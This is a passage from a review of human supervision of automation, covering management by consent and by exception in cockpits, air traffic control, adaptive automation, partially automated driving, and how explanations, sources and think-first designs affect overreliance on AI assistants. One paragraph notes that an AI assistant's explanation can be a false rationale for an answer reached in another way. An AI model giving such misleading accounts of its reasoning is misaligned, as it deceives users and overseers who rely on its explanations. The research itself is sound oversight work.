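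| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Management by consent is level 5, and management by exception in its strict form is level 6. Many researchers use "management by exception" more loosely, for any arrangement in which work continues until a supervisor steps in.

In the experiments described earlier, RoboLeader used management by consent, stopping to wait for an answer each time it recommended a new route for the convoy. The air traffic automation in the Delft experiment used management by exception, carrying out its advice after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

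Dekker and Woods object that the ladder leaves out how a person decides whether and when to step in. Most of the trouble with both arrangements comes from that decision.

### The reasoning for asking first

An operator who only monitors an autopilot can stop paying attention without any immediate consequence. If the automation needs approval, the operator has to respond before each action, when a mistake can still be prevented. The automation still gathers the data, works out a plan and, once approved, carries it out, so the operator should still save most of the effort that full automation would save.

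Requiring consent fits the advice of Onnasch and colleagues that people keep some part in choosing actions where recovery from failures is a serious concern. But that part is small, since approving a finished plan is closer to watching than to planning. Consent may therefore do little for situation awareness, in which case its benefit has to come from the operator checking the plan before the automation acts.

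The argument has a hidden premise, which is that the operator can judge the proposal in the time available. The operator has to know what the action will do and what it ought to do, and must have time to compare the two. The two arrangements differ only when the operator does not respond:

| Operator's response | Under consent | Under exception |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the proposal correctly in time | Right actions go ahead and wrong ones stop | The same |
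| Does not respond | Nothing happens, so right actions come late | Everything goes ahead, including wrong actions |
| Lets everything through without checking | Wrong actions go ahead | The same |

An invented example illustrates the middle row. Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator is too busy to respond to 100 of them. If errors are as common in busy periods as at other times, one of those 100 proposals is wrong. Consent blocks the wrong action but delays 99 right ones, while exception carries out all 100 on time. Consent is the better choice if one wrong action does more harm than 99 delays, or more than 9 delays if the automation is right only 90 per cent of the time.

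The case for requiring consent therefore weakens as automation becomes more reliable, unless the remaining errors are very harmful or happen mostly in busy periods. If 5 of the 10 errors were among the 100 unanswered proposals, consent would be worthwhile if an error did more harm than 19 delays, rather than 99.

### What airline pilots prefer

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control. High time pressure, high workload and less critical tasks shifted their preference towards exception.

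These shifts fit the example, since busy pilots leave more proposals unanswered and a mistake in an unimportant task does little harm. But they also mean that pilots want to give up the consent check when they have the least time to notice what the automation does.

Just over 78 per cent of the pilots surveyed said that automation had surprised them at some time. Many thought it was too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both. Surveys like this record what pilots prefer and remember, but cannot measure whether they catch more errors with the arrangement they prefer.

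The difficulty of overriding automation also matters for consent, because a pilot who refuses a proposal still has to get the aircraft to do something else. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study of pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. More than three-quarters of the problems they reported with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. If approving takes one button and refusing means retyping a route, a pilot with doubts has a reason to approve anyway.

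### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots catch bad proposals when automation needs their consent to act. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught, giving 240 opportunities in all.

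The researchers varied the time pressure and the design of the display. A related conference paper by Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, names the two designs as text and graphics and sorts the conflicts into kinds:

- **Inappropriate goals.** The clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight.
- **Impossible goals.** The clearance clashes with the state of the aircraft, for example by telling the pilot to descend to an altitude above the current one.
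- **Implementation conflicts.** The clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an unexpected or undesirable way.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

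Olson describes a case of that kind. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will now approach from another direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. Because the runway changed as requested, nothing the pilot is likely to check looks wrong.

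According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments but check particular readings to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. They notice when an expected change fails to appear, but an additional change may show up only where they have no reason to look. Asking for their approval does not help, because they check the proposal against the same expectations.

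The cockpit displays also contributed. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect one of the errors still missed the error, which Olson attributes to the page being cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

### The cost of not typing it in

Some of Olson's findings bear on the claim that consent saves work without weakening the check. He reports a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which an automated system loaded air traffic control clearances directly into the flight computer and autopilot controls, so pilots did not have to enter the numbers by hand.

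Pilots with this system knew less about the current state of their aircraft, and they were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some responded late or tried to solve the wrong problem, such as a supposed fault in the autopilot. Entering an altitude by hand seems to have served as an unintended check. If so, a consent system that enters the altitude and asks for approval replaces that check with one that may be weaker.

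Automatic loading may not always have this effect. Olson also cites research suggesting that automation gives pilots a better grasp of their overall route and its hazards, because they no longer have to concentrate on the details. Automatic loading may therefore help them notice a clearance that sends them towards a storm, but make them worse at noticing one with an impossible altitude.

Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours in their current aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training but had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. The 30 pilots were divided by experience, so the groups must have been small and this pattern may be due to chance.

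In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in automation is the opposite of complacency, but pilots who distrust automation may use it less and so know less about how it behaves.

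The experiment probably overstates how well pilots would do in service, because conflicts came up on every descent and a pilot who had caught two or three would expect more. It shows that consent can fail badly as a check, but it had no condition with management by exception, so it doesn't show that that approach would have done better.

### When a manager of exceptions should step in

Dekker and Woods examined the opposite arrangement in "free flight", a 1990s proposal by planners in the United States. Pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The controllers would mostly be supervising flight crews with new equipment rather than fully automatic systems, but their problem is the same.

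Free flight did not exist, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen under it. They briefed four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot on the proposed rules, using mocked-up pages from future handbooks. In the incident they describe at greatest length, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its altitude reporting may also have failed. It last reported 33,000 feet but had just begun to climb. It is heading for its home base, so it might fly on there or land at the nearest suitable airport.

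The group worked through a series of interventions, each milder than the one before:

| Proposal | Objection from the group |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft at once | A scramble for the controller, and wasted airspace |
| Ask every pilot to announce a manoeuvre before making it | Too many messages during an emergency |
| Take control of only the first aircraft in the stream | Those behind remain free to manoeuvre, which could bring aircraft together |
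| Warn the traffic about the silent aircraft | Nobody knows what it will do, so the warning says little |

In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another said the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays. The group had not agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how tightly to control them.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft, because nobody yet knows which ones the problem will affect. A controller who waits has better evidence, but by then the problem is well under way and there is time to give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft. Other incidents in the series, including turbulence and thunderstorms, showed the same link between when and how to intervene.

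They also doubt that experience would solve this. After a close call, controllers would tend to intervene earlier. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so controllers might gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next close call.

The study had six participants, who discussed still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit and were using the rules for the first time. It cannot establish that no amount of training would remove the dilemma. But the core of the argument needs little data, because gathering evidence takes time that is also needed to act.

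An alarm that tells the controller when to step in does not remove the problem either, because somebody has to set its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off before a problem is clear, and if it is high, the controller takes over in the middle of one. Dekker and Woods separate an anomaly, which is something unusual in the process, from an exception, which is a sign that others are not handling the anomaly well. A computer may predict that two aircraft will come too close, but determining whether the crews are already handling the problem is much harder.

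They recommend automation that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that a supervisor can ask questions before it reaches its limit. Olson describes an accident that shows why this could help. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost an engine at high altitude off San Francisco, and its autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level. The crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected the autopilot, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

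### Comparing the two on the same task

Neither set of results shows how people would have done under the other arrangement. A fair comparison has to vary the accuracy of the automation as well as its level, because requiring consent helps only when the automation sometimes proposes an action the operator should refuse. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, varied both in a simulation of operators supervising several uncrewed aircraft.

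Requiring consent is demanding when one operator supervises several vehicles, because the requests for approval add up. If each vehicle produces a new proposal every three minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, six vehicles fill all of the operator's time. If proposals come twice as often, three vehicles are enough to do so. With more vehicles, proposals either wait in a queue under management by consent or go ahead unchecked under management by exception. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) describes an experiment that raised the rate of proposed new plans in three steps for this reason. The researchers thought that people would have to work closely with the automation because it is brittle, but warned that this could cause high workload.

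Vogl and colleagues found poor results when automation switched itself on without the operator's consent, which offers some indirect support for requiring it. But their results concern who decides when to start the automation, not whether the operator approves each action it then takes, such as each turn an autopilot makes.

### Approvals that check nothing

An operator can approve a proposal without having the information to judge it. Olson cites a study of pilots using a flight-planning aid. When the aid failed to account for where hazardous weather was heading, pilots often followed its risky suggestions. They had full authority to refuse, but the aid's calculations were too complex for them to assess. Olson expects people in that position to either accept proposals blindly or interfere with correct actions.

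Requiring a second person's approval as well seems to help less than expected. Olson reports that the second member of a flight crew catches relatively few errors, since both pilots see the same displays and have much the same understanding of the situation. A dispatcher or controller with different information would be a better second check.

Operators can also approve an action too early. A route that a crew enters before leaving the gate may not affect the flight until hours later, when they have partly forgotten it. On long flights, a relief crew may by then be watching the automation carry out a plan that others approved.

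People may approve recommendations out of habit even when they have the right information. In the convoy experiment, participants had to answer every recommendation, yet those who received no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Those who saw the reasons did much better, so requiring an answer was not enough to make people check.

Designers could have the automation ask for consent only before actions that matter, which the surveyed pilots also seemed to want. With fewer requests, operators have more time for each and are less likely to approve it without thinking. The same applies to approval prompts in software agents. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions matter, and the parallel-runway case would probably be left out, since changing a runway is routine and the harm comes from a side effect.

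### A veto that comes too late

Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator notices its proposal, judges it and rejects it in time. If the time allowed is too short for this, the operator is warned of the action but cannot realistically veto it. The arrangement is then closer to level 7 on the scale of automation levels, where the automation acts and informs the operator afterwards.

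A window that is long enough for one proposal may be too short for several. If each check takes 12 seconds and the window is 30 seconds, an operator can check two proposals that arrive together, but the third check would end at 36 seconds, after the automation has acted. The safeguard is therefore most likely to fail in busy periods, when simultaneous proposals are most common.

Giving operators longer to object delays every correct action, unless they can approve it early. It also helps only those who respond to the proposal. Even with 30 seconds to object, participants in the Delft experiment let much of the wrong advice through.

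Operators whose consent is required before automation acts have no deadline, but they are still under time pressure. An aircraft waiting for approval to descend keeps flying, and if its pilot hesitates for long enough, a descent that was right when the automation proposed it will no longer fit the space that remains.

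## Other ways of keeping the operator active

An operator can approve an automated action quickly and without thinking. Other designs leave more of the work with the operator, who may solve problems together with the automation, take a task back now and then, or hand tasks over only when busy. All rely on the idea that people detect failures better when doing a task than when watching it.

Someone who controls a process expects each action to have a certain effect. If a pilot pushes the control column forward and the aircraft responds sluggishly, the pilot has a warning that something is wrong. A pilot who watches an autopilot sees only the result of its corrections, and those corrections can hide a fault until they can no longer compensate for it. People who control a process also have to look at it, and they remember what they have done better than what they have watched. But controlling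 takes attention that someone who only monitors could use to look for faults.

### Controllers against monitors

Experiments in the 1970s supported both sides. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, studied 15 professional pilots who landed a simulated aircraft in very low visibility. The pilots controlled both the aircraft's sideways position and its descent, only one of them, or neither, while an autopilot did the rest. Workload was lowest when pilots only monitored and highest when they were flying. According to Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research, pilots were slower to notice a failure in something they were controlling by hand than in something the autopilot was controlling. The only failures they missed altogether were in what they were controlling by hand. (Gawron reports the workload result the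 wrong way round.)

Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the opposite with a simpler task. Participants either used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen or watched an autopilot do it. They pressed a trigger when they noticed a change in how the system responded, such as the joystick starting to control the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. In the 1978 experiments, people who were steering noticed these changes faster and more accurately. Wickens and Kessel (1979) reported a further test with five participants in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*. Those who were steering were again faster, but slightly less accurate.

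Kessel and Wickens thought that people who were steering might detect the change by feeling it through the joystick. Removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse, so the advantage of steering did not depend on that resistance, although people could still feel their own hand movements.

William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps if it gives a person direct clues to the failure and leaves enough spare attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. Gawron finds this plausible, and it fits both sets of results. In the tracking task, a change in the response affected every movement of the joystick. In the landing task, gusts also moved the aircraft, so a pilot might have mistaken a fault for wind and corrected for it. Stronger wind did slow detection, but workload cannot explain everything, because Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role affected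 detection independently of workload.

A second task can also affect people differently depending on whether they are controlling a system or monitoring it. In a 1980 experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Gawron describes, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were monitoring, while a second tracking task made them worse at it when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation does not necessarily reduce the operator's work and may only change the kind of work. Active control may therefore work better for an operator who also has to talk and plan than for one whose hands are already busy.

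### Working out the solution with the automation

Designers can let the automation propose a solution that the operator then revises. Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, compared three ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft. The research team, from NASA's Ames Research Center and California State University, Long Beach, gave airline pilots a display of surrounding traffic that highlighted each conflict. The pilots then had up to 90 seconds to deal with it:

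- **Automated.** Pilots examined the automation's new route and carried it out, without being able to change it.
- **Interactive.** Pilots received the same kind of proposal but could bend or stretch the route with a drawing tool.
- **Manual.** Pilots drew a new route themselves, while software checked it for conflicts.

After each trial, pilots answered three questions about the situation, such as how far above or below them the nearest aircraft was, while looking at a display of the stationary traffic. They answered 73 per cent correctly in the automated condition, 69 per cent in the interactive one and 72 per cent in the manual one, with no significant difference. But they took 27.2 seconds per answer in the automated condition, compared with 19.6 in the interactive one and 18.2 in the manual one. Dao and colleagues conclude that pilots stay more aware when they take an active part. The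 results more directly show that pilots who took an active part found the answers faster, perhaps because they had just used the display to draw routes.

Even this is uncertain, because every pilot did the automated condition first. The researchers argued that practice did not explain the result, because they found no improvement between the first and second halves of that condition. But pilots learned to use the drawing tool only afterwards, and this training may also have taught them to find things on the display.

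Interactive control appeared to preserve awareness as well as manual control did, but with only 12 pilots the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The analysis also excluded five of the original 17 pilots because they had difficulty learning the display and tools, so the results may not apply to pilots who find such a design hard to use. Dao and colleagues did not measure responses to a faulty resolution or report workload results, so their paper does not show whether taking part helps pilots catch errors or how much effort it requires.

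A study by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), which Gawron describes, comes closer to testing recovery. Thirty maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two aids. One aid diagnosed the problem by itself, and the other required students to enter values from the affected subsystems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automated aid took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one solved problems in a more structured way.

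Entering the values probably made students look at the subsystems before they received a diagnosis, much as typing in an altitude served as a check for Olson's pilots. The design gives up the time and effort that automatic data entry would save, but the automation still makes the diagnosis. The design also requires the student to act each time, whereas pilots in the interactive condition could accept every proposed route unchanged. A pilot who did so would have no larger a role than under management by consent. An optional role is therefore most likely to fail with operators who have stopped checking.

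### Short returns to manual control

Another approach is to automate a task most of the time but regularly give it back to the operator. The reason for trying this is that people who monitor one automated task while doing others by hand can miss many faults. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues that Gawron summarizes, participants kept a cursor on target and managed fuel by hand while either watching for engine faults themselves or monitoring an automated system that did so. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did the task themselves and less than 40 per cent when it was automated. Professional pilots with the automated system detected less than 60 per cent.

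These participants were busy throughout, but that alone did not keep them alert to the engine. Giving an operator unrelated work to prevent boredom may even make things worse, because that work competes with monitoring.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested short returns to manual control in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Partway through the experiment, they gave the engine task back to some participants for ten minutes and then automated it again. One group got the task back regardless of how well they had been monitoring, while people in another group got it back only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups then detected more automation failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated.

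This is promising because the improvement appeared after the automation had resumed, when operators are usually most vulnerable. Doing the task may have reminded participants what to look at, or made them look at the engine display more often. However, they faced repeated failures, so the experiment does not show how well a return to manual control prepares people for a first failure. The experiment was also too short to show how long the benefit lasts or whether occasional practice prevents the loss of skill that happens over years.

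The extra work is easier to estimate. Doing a task by hand for 10 minutes in every hour would lose about a sixth of the effort that automating it saves, plus the effort of switching. Returning the task to the operator during a busy period could do much more harm, because an operator who is already flying the aircraft, managing fuel and talking on the radio may do all three worse during those 10 minutes. Fixed schedules don't account for workload, so designers have looked for ways to transfer tasks at better moments.

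### Sharing tasks according to workload

Adaptive automation moves tasks between the operator and the automation during work. It might take over a task when the operator seems overloaded and give it back when the workload drops. In theory, this relieves the operator at busy times and keeps them in practice the rest of the time.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found that workload was about 0.5 standard deviations lower with adaptive automation than with fixed automation or manual control (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75). Outcomes related to safety and failures improved by about 0.3 (0.05 to 0.55). Both figures are approximate. The second combines responses to failures with situation awareness, and the comparison group mixes fixed automation with manual control, so the result does not show how much better people recover from failures with adaptive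 automation than with fixed automation.

The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the transfer. Johnson reports the largest benefits when the trigger was the operator's estimated state, smaller ones when it was an event such as an emergency, and the smallest and least consistent ones when it was poor performance. In some experiments by Sauer and colleagues, automation that stepped in after poor performance increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Operators may see such a transfer as a correction and worry about the next one. Only two of the 35 studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

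Another drawback of handing tasks to the automation during busy periods is that, if it fails then, the operator has to take them back when there is least time for them. The design keeps operators active in quiet periods, but the failures that are hardest to handle may come in busy ones.

### Suggested and forced handoffs

Vogl and colleagues' study of 24 US Army aviators, which also tested a transparent display, compared automation that suggests a transfer with automation that imposes one. The aviators steered a cursor, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel. A computer model estimated their workload only from the combination of tasks on the screen, so a novice and an expert in the same situation received the same estimate.

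With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator chose whether to do so. With forced handoff, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. Each aviator did a 10-minute session with both kinds of handoff, with and without a transparency panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for a handoff. The automation did each task about as well as a novice or slightly better, with a target score of 80 per cent on three tasks and 85 per cent on steering.

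The averages below are for the four combinations, with performance scores arranged so that higher is better:

| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
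| Anticipating events (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated trust in the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

These averages do not support most of the drawbacks that Vogl and colleagues attribute to the panel. Rated workload hardly differed, while multitasking and anticipation were clearly better with the panel, and monitoring was slightly better. The team reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would mean a higher workload, and seems to have overlooked this when interpreting them. Understanding is an exception, as it was better without the panel. Their advice to hide the extra information by default has much weaker support than their summary suggests.

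The evidence for voluntary handoff is more consistent. Aviators who made the handoff decision themselves did better on the radio task and understood the situation better, both with and without the panel. Both advantages were larger with the panel, although the difference was not statistically significant for the radio task. These aviators did somewhat worse on questions about what was currently on the screen, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.64 under forced handoff. Voluntary handoff had no significant effect on rated workload, so the extra decisions did not seem to add much effort.

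The advantage in understanding may come partly from how the researchers tested it. One sample question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Someone who turned on the automation is more likely to know this than someone whose automation switched itself on. This knowledge is useful, because operators need to know which tasks are automated to notice when one is not being done properly. But it does not show that the aviators knew more about the tasks themselves.

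The results on trust are also ambiguous. Questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handoff. The clearest difference was that aviators looked at the automated fuel task less when they had chosen to automate it. Vogl and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but looking less at imperfect automation can also lead operators to miss its failures. They did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes, so it is unknown which type of handoff is better for failure recovery.

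### Drivers who have to supervise

Partially automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Some cars enforce this with sensors that check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partial automation with manual driving. Positive figures in this table mean that drivers had a higher workload, looked away more or did more side tasks, such as using a phone, with partial automation:

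| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, in simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, on real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

On average, drivers had no clear reduction in workload but paid less attention to the road. The evidence on side tasks is weaker because the large effect comes from only three groups of drivers in simulators, and the effect on real roads was not significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results on workload and side tasks.

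The average workload ratings hide a difference between drivers with and without a side task. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving 0.58 standard deviations more demanding than supervising the automation. Without a side task, their ratings hardly differed. Automation may noticeably reduce drivers' effort only when they have something else to do, which gives them a reason to take up the side tasks that the rule forbids. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers also look for other activities because supervising is boring.

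One way to keep drivers active is to make them look at the road and hold the wheel. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a closed track. After about 30 minutes of reliable automated driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

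These drivers were physically engaged and could have seen and steered around the obstacle, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Neither a steering-wheel sensor nor an eye-tracking camera can detect that expectation. Drivers using partial automation still hold the wheel, but they no longer decide where to steer as they would in manual driving.

The failure in this experiment was also hard to notice, because nothing about the car changed. Gawron describes a 1968 study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 where it slowly drifted off course. When a car fails to brake, there is no drift, and the only sign is that the expected braking has not happened. To notice that, a driver has to be thinking about what the car should do next.

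Requiring hands on the wheel gives up one of the main attractions of automation, the freedom to do something else, for a limited gain. It may prevent crashes caused by drivers looking at their phones, and it shortens the time a driver needs to take over after deciding to act. Requiring drivers to choose when to change lanes or how to pass an obstacle would involve them more, but it would also give them back much of the work that the automation was meant to do.

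## Explanations and stated confidence from AI assistants

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and does written work on request. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate more of it. Users face much the same problem as operators with a decision aid, because they have to decide whether to rely on an answer that may be wrong. The remedies are also similar, in that an assistant can give reasons for its answer, link to sources or state how confident it is.

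Unlike most operator aids, an AI assistant explains its answers by generating more text, so the explanation can be a false rationale for an answer the model reached in another way.

The other is that checking an answer may take as long as doing the task. Someone choosing between two uncrewed vehicles can check the advice by comparing a few numbers on a map, but someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page contract has to read the contract to be sure the summary leaves out nothing important.

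### Explanations that persuade

Researchers tested AI explanations before chat assistants were common. Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. In such tasks, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with the AI more often.

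Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

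People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the AI's confidence figure. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people given explanations instead caught about 5 percentage points more of the AI's errors, possibly because most people could spot those errors without help.

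The researchers also tested adaptive explanations, which covered only the recommended answer when the AI was confident and also covered the alternative when it was not. People agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to spot the AI's confident errors and solve the problems themselves when they doubted its advice. Operators face the same two difficulties with a confidence display. Some participants followed a simple rule, such as accepting any recommendation with confidence above 85 per cent, which lets through every error above that threshold.

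### Making people think first

If people accept an explanation without examining it, designers can try to make them think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions:

- **On demand.** People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** People made their own decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
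- **Wait.** People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The analysis covered 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it with estimates of carbohydrate content and flavour. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Other participants had no AI, or saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. The table gives results for choosing the right ingredient to remove:

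| Measure | No AI | Immediate explanation | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all questions | 42 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49 per cent | 8 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Not applicable | 64 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The second row resembles the failure-recovery penalty. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation at once did 41 percentage points worse than people without AI. The three think-first designs reduced the gap to 22 points, with no significant differences among them.

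Overall accuracy did not improve, however, so people must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. Judging from the averages, they answered those questions correctly about 72 per cent of the time with an immediate explanation and 67 per cent with a think-first design. Thinking first seems to have made people rely somewhat less on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is mainly a correlation in which people who did better on the AI's errors tended to like and trust the system less. People found the think-first designs more complex than immediate explanations, but average ratings of preference and trust did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers also found that the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped others, but only on the stricter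 measure, which also required the best replacement ingredient. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examined how people's habits relate to overreliance (accepting a model's wrong answers). The researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's responses and measured how much of it ended up in participants' work. Participants who overrelied least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the response. Those who overrelied most kept returning to the chatbot's text. Careful people may both read the task closely and accept fewer errors, so the study does not show that asking others to read the task first would help them do the same.

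Thinking first also suits some tasks better than others. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but someone who wants a first draft of a report would gain little from an assistant that made them write their own before it helped.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. On this account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit when choosing whether to accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or check the answer, perhaps with the help of the explanation. If checking takes as much effort with the explanation as without it, people have no new reason to check. Overreliance should fall only when an explanation makes checking easier or when a right answer becomes more valuable.

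Suppose that an assistant gives a wrong answer one time in ten, that acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, and that checking always exposes an error. Checking then saves an average of 3 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If a page of reasoning takes 4 minutes to verify, users are better off accepting the answer without reading the reasoning. Checking becomes worthwhile if the assistant instead points to the sentence in a document that settles the question, and reading it takes 1 minute.

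The same calculation shows why better assistants may receive less scrutiny. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, a check is worth at most 18 seconds of a person's time, and the 1-minute check saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes. People who skip the check are not necessarily careless, but they will miss the rare error.

The account assumes that users have some idea of how often the assistant is wrong. An explanation can change both that estimate and the effort needed to check an answer. If a fluent explanation makes an answer seem almost certainly right, users may check less even though checking has become easier.

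### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest language-model experiment discussed here, which separated the effects of explanations and sources. Each of the 308 participants got eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they were not told whether their own answers were correct.

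| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes per question, right answers | Minutes per question, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 per cent | 78 per cent | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78 per cent | 83 per cent | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73 per cent | 68 per cent | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 80 per cent | 77 per cent | 1.30 | 1.44 |

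Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a remedy for overreliance should do.

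The improvement was small in absolute terms. Calculating sensitivity (d′) from the group averages gives about −0.3 with the answer alone and 0.15 with sources, where 0 means people cannot tell right answers from wrong. Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also added about 11 seconds per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, perhaps because people then had to resolve a conflict between the answer and the linked page.

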